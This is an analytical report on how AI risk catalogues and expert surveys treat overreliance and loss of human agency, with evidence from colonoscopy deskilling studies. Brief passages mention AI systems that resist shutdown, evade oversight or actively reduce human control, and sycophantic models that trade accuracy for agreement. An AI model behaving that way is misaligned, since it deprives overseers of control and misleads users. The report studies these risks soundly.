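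Most broad catalogues mention this harm in some form, but only half of the documents have an entry in the domain, partly because some of them are narrower. The collection includes *SafetyBench*, a set of multiple-choice questions for testing language models, and a survey of AI alignment that has risks in only one of the seven domains. The database also records only the categories that a document names, so a document can discuss overreliance at length under another heading without adding an entry to the domain. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, for instance, has no entry in the domain, although its 2024 interim edition has one in 5.1.

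In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, an independent website that republishes the database, had 53 entries in 5.1 and 42 in 5.2, or about 3% and 2.4% of all 1,725 risks. The change since 2025 is smaller than it looks, because the earlier percentages left out risks the team could not classify. In its guidance for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends its own pages over copies of its database such as PromptRiskDB.

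Counting entries is a poor way to measure how much attention a harm gets, because some authors divide their subjects more finely than others. The website lists 50 of the 53 entries in 5.1 by source, and 23 of those 50 come from four DeepMind publications. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* alone supplies 14. DeepMind also provided the first version of this category, so the fit between the category and its entries is weak evidence that the category suits the rest of the literature. The concern about agency in 5.2 has more varied origins, including a United Nations framework and a British government paper. PromptRiskDB lists 42 entries there from 23 documents, only seven of them from DeepMind.

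### Similar entries, different subdomains

The boundary between 5.1 and 5.2 is easiest to test on entries that describe nearly the same thing. The first comes from IBM's catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Atlas. PromptRiskDB's *Over- or under-reliance* describes over-reliance as a person trusting a model too much and accepting output that is likely to be wrong. The MIT team put this entry in 5.1.

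A second entry, listed in PromptRiskDB as *Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy*, concerns people who habitually trust an AI's suggestions. They may come to depend on it without good reason or ask its advice on matters outside its expertise, and users who lack confidence or are in distress are more likely to do so. Much of this would fit the definition of 5.1, but the entry is in 5.2.

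The third comes from a 2023 article on ChatGPT by Nah and colleagues. In the passage that PromptRiskDB uses for its *Over-reliance* entry, they warn that users may trust ChatGPT's answers and adopt them out of habit without checking. They note that a search engine offers several sources, whereas ChatGPT gives one specific answer. They say the habit could impede creativity, critical thinking and problem-solving, and produce automation bias. This entry is also in 5.2, although IBM's entry in 5.1 has almost the same name.

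A rule of classifying each risk by the furthest consequence its source mentions could explain these decisions. IBM describes only the acceptance of wrong output, whereas the other two sources also describe lost autonomy or weaker skills. But the published definitions do not include such a rule, and a coder who looked first at the user's behavior could reasonably put all three in 5.1.

IBM's own catalogue separates over-reliance from loss of human agency more clearly. It lists over-reliance among the risks of a model's output. *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025), another page in the catalogue, describes a shift of thinking, decisions and control from people to machines, which the catalogue lists under societal impact. The copy of the MIT database has two entries from the catalogue in 5.1 and one in 5.2.

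Subdomain 5.2 also contains a much larger concern than users who do not check ChatGPT's answers. PromptRiskDB's *Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems* reproduces a British government warning that organizations keep giving more control to flawed AI systems because these are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. This risk concerns the way institutions run, whereas failing to check answers is a habit that a person could quickly break. The two may be connected, since a society of people who have stopped checking answers would be slow to notice that it had given up control.

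The codes for these entries are as follows, along with a fifth that has none.

| Entry | Subdomain | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over- or under-reliance (IBM) | 5.1 | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Overreliance undermining user autonomy | 5.2 | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Over-reliance on ChatGPT | 5.2 | Other | Unintentional | Other |
| Handing over control to misaligned AI (UK government) | 5.2 | Human | Unintentional | Other |
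| Gradual loss of control | None | None | None | None |

PromptRiskDB's entry *Gradual loss of control* describes AI that becomes so useful that it displaces people from paid work and leaves them without autonomy or the means to live. The text evidently comes from a 2025 paper by Chin, which models gradual loss of control as one of six catastrophic risks. Subdomain 5.2 covers the subject through two other entries from the same paper, but a reader who filters the database by 5.2 will not see this entry, which is among the gravest descriptions of the harm.

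### Entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy has three fields. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action. Intent records whether the risk is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, which the team takes to mean use by the public as well as by developers. Each field also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit more than one answer.

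These fields do not separate 5.1 from 5.2. IBM's entry and the entry on user autonomy have the same codes but are in different subdomains. The ChatGPT entry and the entry on autonomy are in the same subdomain and differ in two of the three codes, although both describe people who trust a machine out of habit. The government's warning differs from IBM's entry only in timing.

The totals for March 2025 show a looser pattern:

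| | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: human / AI / other | 45% / 22% / 33% | 29% / 26% / 45% |
| Intent: intentional / unintentional / other | 12% / 61% / 27% | 16% / 39% / 45% |
| Timing: before deployment / after / other | 0% / 94% / 6% | 0% / 74% / 26% |

Subdomain 5.1 most often contains mistakes that people make unintentionally, while in 5.2 the most common code for both entity and intent is "other". Slattery and colleagues suggest that the literature on such risks is more contested or less coherent than the literature on fraud, for example, or that the risks are more complex. A simpler possible explanation is that reliance involves both a person and a system. When a persuasive assistant meets a trusting user, both contribute to the result, but the entity field has no code for "both", so such cases are coded "other" along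 with those that are merely vague.

"Intentional" does not imply malice. A company that automates its decisions to save money expects machines to make those decisions, even if it wishes nobody harm. The coders were not entirely consistent about this. Slattery and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* for the worry that organizations may hand over control to stay competitive or reduce costs. The coders marked the paper's only entry in 5.2 as intentional, but they marked a similar warning from the British government as unintentional.

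The timing field adds little in this domain. Nobody can depend on a product before it is in use, so the zeros before deployment are expected. The field records when the harm occurs, not when somebody could have prevented it. Design can still play a part, as in DeepMind's explanation of overreliance, which begins with human-like features that a developer builds in before release.

### Parts of the harm in other domains

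Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks belong in several domains, but assign each one to the single category that seems most relevant. As a result, some risks in the literature that involve relying on AI are outside domain 5.

The category closest to 5.1 is 3.1, false or misleading information, which covers errors that lead users to false beliefs and undermine their autonomy. A missed tumor could be classified under 3.1 because the software gave a wrong reading, or under 5.1 because the radiologist accepted it. The choice affects who appears responsible, since the coders named AI as the cause of 90% of the risks in 3.1 but only 22% in 5.1.

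Subdomain 3.2, on the loss of a shared reality, includes the concern that people who rely too much on personalized AI sources will no longer agree on what is true. More surprisingly, the team's description of subdomain 4.3, on fraud and scams, includes the worry that students who regularly rely on AI for schoolwork will not develop intellectually. It is there because the sources discuss it together with cheating, but students who use AI with their teacher's approval could be harmed just as much.

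The MIT taxonomy places effects on work in domain 6. Subdomain 6.2 includes jobs that become monotonous as AI takes over the complex tasks. Subdomain 6.3, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, covers declining appreciation for human skills and a culture that grows more uniform. Both are relevant to deskilling, since people have less reason to learn a skill that nobody values or pays for. Ibrahim and colleagues count cultural uniformity among the harms of overreliance, but the MIT taxonomy lists it separately as an economic and cultural risk.

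The last neighboring subdomain, 7.1, covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, including systems that resist shutdown or evade oversight. The UK Government's *Frontier AI* paper has a chapter on loss of control with two parts, one on people handing over control and one on AI systems that might actively reduce human control. In the MIT taxonomy, the first part is in 5.2, while the second matches the definition of 7.1. There is a good case for separating them, since people can hand over control to a system that isn't working against them, and this calls for different remedies. But someone who looks up only one of the subdomains will not learn that the government presented them as two routes to the same outcome.

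These choices also affect the tool described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), which uses the same subdomains to bring together risks, reported incidents and laws. Someone drafting rules on overreliance could open subdomain 5.1 and see all three together, but would miss the entries on ChatGPT and user autonomy. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the incident data, where each incident has only one domain even if it spans several. The tool can also search all the data by keyword or meaning, which is less likely to miss entries on this harm.

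### Why the team coded risks as presented

Some of the inconsistency results from the team's decision to code each risk as the source presented it and to try not to guess what was meant. This principle comes from grounded theory, an approach in social research that draws categories from the material itself. It also served as a check on the method, because a borrowed framework will appear to fit well if researchers reinterpret every risk to suit it.

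Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that when authors write that a model generates biased text, the coders record AI as the cause, even if those authors blame the developers. The same can happen with reliance. "Users trust the system too much" and "the system induces too much trust" may describe the same event, but the first wording suggests a human cause and the second an AI cause. The codes are therefore better evidence of how people write about overreliance than of what causes it.

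One person extracted each risk and another coded it, with team discussion where needed. Slattery and colleagues warn that this process could introduce errors and bias. At the screening stage, two people agreed on 21 of 23 trial articles. Because only one person coded each risk, there is no agreement figure for the choice between 5.1 and 5.2, where one would be particularly useful. A second person could code the 95 entries in a day or two.

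The larger gap is that the database has no field for scale, so it does not show whether a risk affects a person, a profession or a country. The original headings do not reliably show this either. For example, the entry on user autonomy appears under "societal impacts" in its source, although the text is about individual users and their states of mind.

The repository has no field for severity or likelihood. An expert who reviewed the Causal Taxonomy advised the team to consider recording both because they matter to policy, and the team left this for future work. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as a catalogue and make no claim about which risks are more important. A user who no longer checks ChatGPT's answers and a population that can no longer support itself each get one row. The initiative has since collected judgments of severity in a separate survey of experts, but a single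 rating for subdomain 5.2 would have to cover both of those cases.

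## How 272 experts rated the severity of the MIT categories

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the 24 MIT subdomains could do by 2030. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when the whole panel named the risks that worried them most. The gap is probably due in part to the severity scale, which doesn't account for the loss of skills or of the power to decide.

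### Three rounds of anonymous ratings

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous name to sway the others, and repetition lets people who misread a question correct themselves. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with optional written reasons. In October they saw the combined ratings and one another's comments, and could revise their answers. They could revise again in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They also received summaries of the comments, written by a language model, with the original comments underneath.

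Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Overreliance had 111 raters and loss of agency had 127, both above the average of 96, so a shortage of specialists does not explain their scores.

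### From 100 points to a score

Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely a given risk was to cause each one over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, gives the exact question on its results page.

The experts gave their ratings for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue as they are and take no further precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

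Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 25 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The levels count as 1 to 5, so the mean severity is (5 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 3.15, a little above substantial. The 10 points for catastrophic harm mean a 10% probability of catastrophe.

Another expert might give 85 points to substantial harm and 15 to severe. The mean is again 3.15, but this expert sees no chance of a catastrophe, so the two results need to be read together.

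The example also shows that "severity" has an unusual meaning in this study, because the score includes how likely the experts think each level is. A harm that would be terrible but will probably not happen before 2030 gets a low score.

### Twentieth by severity, eighth by concern

Saeri and colleagues tabulate exact scores for the five most severe risks and show the other 19 in charts. Their text still limits what the numbers for overreliance and loss of agency could be.

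| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5–10% |
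| Loss of human agency (5.2) | At most 3.44 | Above 5% | 5–10% |

The last column is based on two findings. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe, and only five had more than 10%. The other two of the five were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Mitigations also lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Overreliance ranked 20th by mean severity but may still be one of them, because the two measures can rank risks differently. For example, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same mean severity, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ by almost five percentage points.

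A rank of 20th may also exaggerate how much the categories differ in severity. The top five scores lie within 0.05 points of each other, and Saeri and colleagues report that expected harm clusters around "substantial", so first and twentieth place are probably less than a point apart. The rank doesn't represent a consensus either. The team set a threshold for agreement on questions about vulnerability and responsibility, but for severity it reports averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

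For the question about concern, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance came eighth and loss of agency was also outside the top five, so at most 21.6% of experts chose either one. Votes were spread widely across the risks, so a risk could rank high with a modest share.

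Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons why overreliance ranked so differently on the two lists. Experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were on their minds, or they may have cared about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture. The first is plausible, since 111 self-declared specialists rated the severity of overreliance while the whole panel voted on concern. The trade publication PPC Land favors the second in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, which attributes the gap to experts weighing slow harms differently from a scale built mainly around deaths and money. The experts' comments somewhat support this reading.

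### Court filings and irreversible decline

Saeri and colleagues published three to five comments on each risk, chosen partly because they reflected views several experts shared. The comments show what some raters had in mind, but not how many shared each view.

One expert who rated the severity of overreliance pointed to lawyers who had filed briefs with content invented by AI. The expert estimated that this could easily cost $10,000 in a single case, and so found negligible or minor harm hard to envision. Minor financial loss starts at $10,000 on the study's scale, so one such brief would barely count as minor, while a hundred would reach the $1 million threshold for substantial loss. This example shows overreliance in the narrow sense of accepting wrong output, where the loss has a specific amount and date.

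Another expert, explaining a vote for overreliance as a top concern, described human judgment gradually eroding as societies delegate more decisions to AI. The expert said this process "evolves silently", reinforces itself and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on AI. This harm is much closer to enfeeblement than to a bad court filing, and it would fit the MIT definition of loss of agency at least as well as that of overreliance. If other experts also had these two different harms in mind, that could explain why overreliance ranks low by severity and high by concern.

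The comments on loss of agency vary just as much. One expert wrote about people using chatbots as therapists, which the expert linked to suicide, and gave severe harm a probability of 10%. This kind of emotional dependence falls under the definition of overreliance, not loss of agency. Another expert cited gradual disempowerment and the possibility that society's values become locked in, and gave catastrophe a probability of 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. So two raters could give the same number of points to almost unrelated events.

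A third expert, who chose loss of agency as a top concern, worried that millions of AI agents would interact in ways nobody had planned, and that people would depend on them too much to switch them off and find the fault. The same expert thought the problem would be neglected over the next five years, which might be the only time to prevent the worst outcomes. This is a good reason to be concerned now, but it would not justify a high score for harm before 2030.

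### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, as the most vulnerable groups. Both had median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all risks. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

The panel rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries overall. Health care stood out for overreliance, with a median rating of 4. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes this rating to the immediate harm to people when medical AI fails. That explains concern about errors such as a radiologist missing a tumor, but it doesn't account for the risk that hospital staff lose the ability to read scans unaided.

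One expert raised several vulnerability ratings between rounds, arguing that the panel was underestimating the problem. The expert reasoned that generative AI is nearly accurate, so people gradually lose their suspicion of it and are unprepared when it makes a large error.

Under the study's definition, an actor is vulnerable if it would suffer harm from a risk and if its people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. A hospital that relies heavily on AI is therefore also more exposed to security flaws, false information and system failures. Overreliance is one of the 24 risks, but its severity score does not include its effect of making many of the others worse.

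The panel assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned users and affected stakeholders at most a moderate share. Experts disagreed more in their comments on reliance. One blamed the firms that deploy the models, because they can ignore safeguards against overreliance and have incentives to do so. Another held users primarily responsible for preserving their own agency, and expected low-cost measures to depend on how well users understood AI. A third changed developers' rating from highly to primarily responsible because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep.

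### A scale with no column for skill

To make the levels concrete, the team gave the experts a rubric adapted from CSET's harm framework and a severity scale by Simon Mylius. The rubric describes each level of harm in ten areas, three of which are shown here, abridged.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most |
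| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant restrictions for thousands of people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread violations affecting thousands |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Abolition of rights across continents |

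The other seven areas are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, democratic norms, and privacy. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied.

None of the ten areas covers lost skill, weaker judgment or the loss of power over one's own decisions. The rights column comes closest, but its levels describe restrictions and violations, and people who let AI choose their careers have not lost any right. The most serious level of toxic content includes an inability to discern facts, but that loss of judgment comes from polluted information, not lack of practice. No area covers psychological harm either, although Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that would. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would count if it led to self-harm, but otherwise an expert would have to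 fit it into a column meant for something else.

The radiology case from the beginning shows what this leaves out.

| Stage | What the rubric covers | Likely level | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist accepts a wrong reading | The patient's illness or death | 2 or 3 | The habit of deferring to the software |
| A department loses its skill | Disruption when the system fails; the cost of retraining | 1 to 3 | The lost skill itself |
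| A country can no longer read scans unaided | Deaths or a breakdown of services if the software fails | 1 while it works, perhaps 4 if it fails | The lost ability to check or replace the software |

The first stage is easy to score. On this scale, a serious illness without a death is minor harm, and one death is substantial harm. If the same mistake killed more than 99 people across a health service, the harm would be severe.

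At the second stage, the score depends on events surrounding the loss of skill. A brief local outage would be negligible, while a failure that shut down hospitals across a region would be substantial. If a hospital spent $2 million retraining its staff to read scans, that would be a substantial financial loss. A hospital that accepted the loss of skill would avoid that cost and could get a lower score, even though it would be worse off.

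The rubric captures only part of the harm in the third stage. As long as the software works, nobody dies from its errors, the health service may save money, and an expert has no reason to rate the harm above negligible in any column. If the software fails, the deaths could make the harm severe, and an expert could assign some points to that possibility. But those points would cover only the accidents that dependence might cause. They would leave out the country's loss of the power to decide how to diagnose its sick, which is a harm even if there is never an accident.

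The team recognized the same kind of problem with AI welfare. The rubric does not include AI systems among those who can suffer harm, so it could not measure risks to their welfare directly. The team instructed experts to adapt the rights column, which several found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to interpret its low ratings as a judgment that it was unimportant. They gave no such warning for loss of agency. The cases differ, since the rubric includes people and omits only one way of harming them, but part of the warning would also apply to agency.

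Experts may also have expressed some of their concern about agency in their ratings of power centralization, which ranked fourth by severity. In discussing why several risks, including power centralization, persist despite mitigations, Saeri and colleagues cite an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that economies and states share power with ordinary people partly because they need people's labor, thought and consent. AI could weaken that check by making people less necessary. The rubric's columns on democracy and rights fit power centralization better, so an expert worried about this process could have expressed the worry there.

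### Slow harm within a five-year limit

The missing column would matter less if the experts could have rated the eventual effects of losing skill, but the question covered only five years. Suppose the members of a profession lose 2% of their remaining unaided skill every year. After five years they have lost about 10%, which they may not notice as long as their tools work. After thirty years they have lost about 45%. Even an expert who foresaw this would have to leave the last twenty-five years out of the score.

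The team had reasonable grounds for the limit. It worried that a shorter period would tie the experts too closely to current systems, and that ten to fifteen years would add much more uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful. Estimates of how well doctors will read scans in 2040 would be mostly guesswork. The low rank for overreliance may be right for the period the experts were asked about, because a biological attack could kill a great many people before 2030 and deskilling almost certainly will not.

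Slowness alone does not produce a low score. Environmental harm and inequality also build up gradually, yet the experts gave them a 12% and an 11% probability of catastrophe even with mitigations. Environmental damage has its own column in the rubric, and unemployment does at least part of its harm through lost income, which can be measured in dollars. Deskilling has no column, and its financial cost is hard to see while AI does the work cheaply. Slow harms are therefore most likely to get low scores when they are also hard to express in deaths, dollars or violated rights.

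Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found the thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. Most of the rubric describes events that happen at a particular time, such as an outage, a data breach or the collapse of a government, but a profession can lose a skill without any such event.

The environmental column suggests a better way to handle this. It grades harm partly by whether nature can recover, from minor reversible damage to irreversible damage to habitats. A column for skills could start with a lapse that a few weeks of practice would repair and end with the loss of a skill that nobody alive could teach. Experts would still have to guess about the distant future, but they could score a loss that was becoming irreversible before it had killed anyone.

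The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which publicized the study, comes close to describing such a harm. It reports that experts worried that overreliance, along with false information and fraud, could reshape business and society even without a catastrophe. Such a change could be profound and still score low in all ten columns.

### How much weight the probabilities can bear

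Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, pointed out in response to the results that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports his comparison and the researchers' warning not to combine the figures for separate risks, because a single disaster could belong to several overlapping categories.

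The comparison with aviation also needs caution because aviation regulators can draw on records of many flights and accidents, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They also cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

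Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, as 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, since estimates of 1% and 10% would count as agreeing.

The financial threshold makes the definition even looser. The team raised the threshold for catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after six experts tested the survey, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Published comments on scams and cyberattacks treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Such losses would be serious but hardly equivalent to a million deaths, and the team accepts that the thresholds in different columns may not match.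 An expert who gave a 10% probability of catastrophe could therefore have had either mass death or only large financial losses in mind.

The difference between the two scenarios is also less precise than it looks. The expert who mentioned the court filings noticed that mitigations had shifted the overreliance ratings by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of this came from a tendency to choose round numbers. Another objected to the idea of "cost-effective" mitigations for overreliance, because nuclear operators do not economize on safety that way.

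In a reply to Slattery's post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo, who was not part of the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If the answer was "not much", AI might have become associated with existing dangers without adding to them. This objection is strongest for risks such as fraud and cyberattacks, which were common before AI. Overreliance on AI is new, but some of the harms it can lead to, such as radiologists missing tumors, also occurred before AI.

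The experts were asked to rate the harm from each risk without weighing it against the benefits. For overreliance, an expert would count the tumors that doctors miss because they trust the software, but not the extra tumors they find with its help, as they did in the Swedish screening trial.

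## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research for governments, whereas Saeri and colleagues collected the judgments of individual experts. The January 2025 edition discusses reliance on AI in several chapters but has no section on it. The February 2026 edition has a section on "risks to human autonomy", grouped under risks to society, although most of the section's evidence concerns individual users.

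### Who writes the report and how it sorts risks

The report originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's page for the interim version.

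Ninety-six experts worked on *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and more than 100 guided *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Both groups included an advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

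Both editions deal with general-purpose AI and sort its risks into three groups, largely by cause. Malicious use covers people who use AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack. Malfunctions are cases in which a system fails or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Systemic risks result from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. (In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal term with a different meaning.)

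| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labor market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labor market; human autonomy |

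The radiology case is hard to divide between these groups. The software's wrong reading is a malfunction, and a country's dependence on the software is a systemic risk, but the radiologist's decision to trust it could go in either group.

The second edition cut the systemic group from six risks to two, one of which, autonomy, is new. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left much of the broader social impact to a UN panel. Autonomy is an odd fit for that scope, since the section cites automation bias in aviation, which involved far simpler machines. But the edition also concentrates on issues that remain particularly uncertain, and autonomy is certainly one of them. Its inclusion therefore doesn't show that Bengio and colleagues consider it more serious than privacy or bias.

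### Reliance in four chapters of the first edition

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) treats overreliance mainly as a reliability problem that arises when people misjudge what AI can do. Its main example is GPT-4, a language model that scored around the top 10% of test takers in a simulated bar exam. Some lawyers took the score as a reason to use the model at work. A later analysis found that it did substantially worse when compared with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. Lawyers who had used it without adequate checks faced professional consequences for its errors.

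On this account, better testing, plainer communication and better-informed users should reduce overreliance. That is plausible in the lawyers' case, but these measures would not reduce dependence on a tool that works well.

In the chapter on the labor market, Bengio's team cites a study in which ChatGPT improved some of the things workers could do, but the workers mostly did not retain the skills and knowledge once they lost access. The workers had not had those skills before, so this is not deskilling in the strict sense of *AI as Teammate*. But an employer who relied on the improved performance would still be in trouble if the tool disappeared. The chapter also covers a loss of agency that workers do not choose, when employers use software to assign tasks, monitor productivity and influence hiring and firing decisions.

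Automation bias also appears in the discussion of technical safeguards. One common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an AI system does. Bengio's team warns that such people tend to trust the system more than its designers intended, so automation bias, itself a harm, also weakens a safeguard against other harms. It appears a fourth time in the section on loss of control, where it helps explain how a whole society might stop supervising its machines.

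This scattering may explain why the first edition has no entry in the human-computer interaction domain of the MIT database.

### Autonomy and its parts

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Authenticity, its first component, means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation. Agency, the second, is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation.

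The scheme can classify some cases that fit poorly into the MIT subdomains. A doctor who makes every decision herself but can no longer read a scan unaided has lost competence, and with it some of her agency. Skilled doctors whose hospital forbids them to overrule the software lose agency but keep their competence, at least for a while. If a chatbot steadily validates a patient's suspicion of vaccines until he refuses them all, the main damage is to his authenticity.

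The second edition classifies deliberate manipulation as malicious use, whereas DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy lists it next to overreliance. The report's autonomy section covers unintended influences on belief, including AI-generated errors and sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most concrete evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Bengio and colleagues report that three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without it had dropped by 6%.

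The 6% figure is in percentage points. Sánchez, reviewing the original study by Budzyń and colleagues, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterward, a drop of about 21% relative to the original rate. A relative drop of only 6% would have left the rate at 26.7%.

Budzyń and colleagues used past records from four endoscopy centers in Poland to compare examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it entered routine practice and the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 795 of these examinations before and 648 after. At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later examinations, but they found them in 145. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect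 could be modest or very large. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study measures something that matters to patients, since finding more adenomas reduces later bowel cancer and death. Its weakness is that nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Sánchez points out that a trend over time, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the result. The last is a particular concern because, once the software was in routine use, doctors may have examined different kinds of patients without it than they had before.

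Even if AI caused the whole decline, the study could not show that the loss lasts. The doctors had used the software for at most three months, and the comparison does not cover later periods or doctors who stopped using it. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing skill. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a review, describes the result as a possible dependence effect and notes uncertainty about whether changes in focus or gaze explain it. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search properly again within days of losing it, while one who no longer recognizes a flat adenoma would need retraining.

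Other specialists are similarly cautious about the finding. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* stresses that the study was observational. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a slightly different fall, of 6.3 percentage points to 22.1%, and also describes it as a potential deskilling effect. Sánchez searched the literature on medical AI for direct evidence of deskilling and found only this study.

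A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses the question with doctors of varying experience, whereas the Polish doctors were all experienced. It measures the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Norway's quality registry uses this as a stand-in for adenoma detection, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable. The Norwegian researchers say evidence is still scarce on whether the software improves or erodes skill over time.

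The software raised detection in randomized trials, but the same team notes that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on its benefit. This affects how much the Polish result matters, because a clinic that gains a lot with the software on might accept some loss when it is off, while a clinic that gains little has less reason to take the risk.

### Uncorrected errors and borrowed opinions

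Experiments on automation bias test whether people catch a system's mistakes while using it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Some may therefore have left errors in place without believing the suggestions were right.

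People with a more favorable attitude toward AI also corrected fewer errors. They presumably held that attitude before the study, so this correlation does not show that the attitude caused the lapses.

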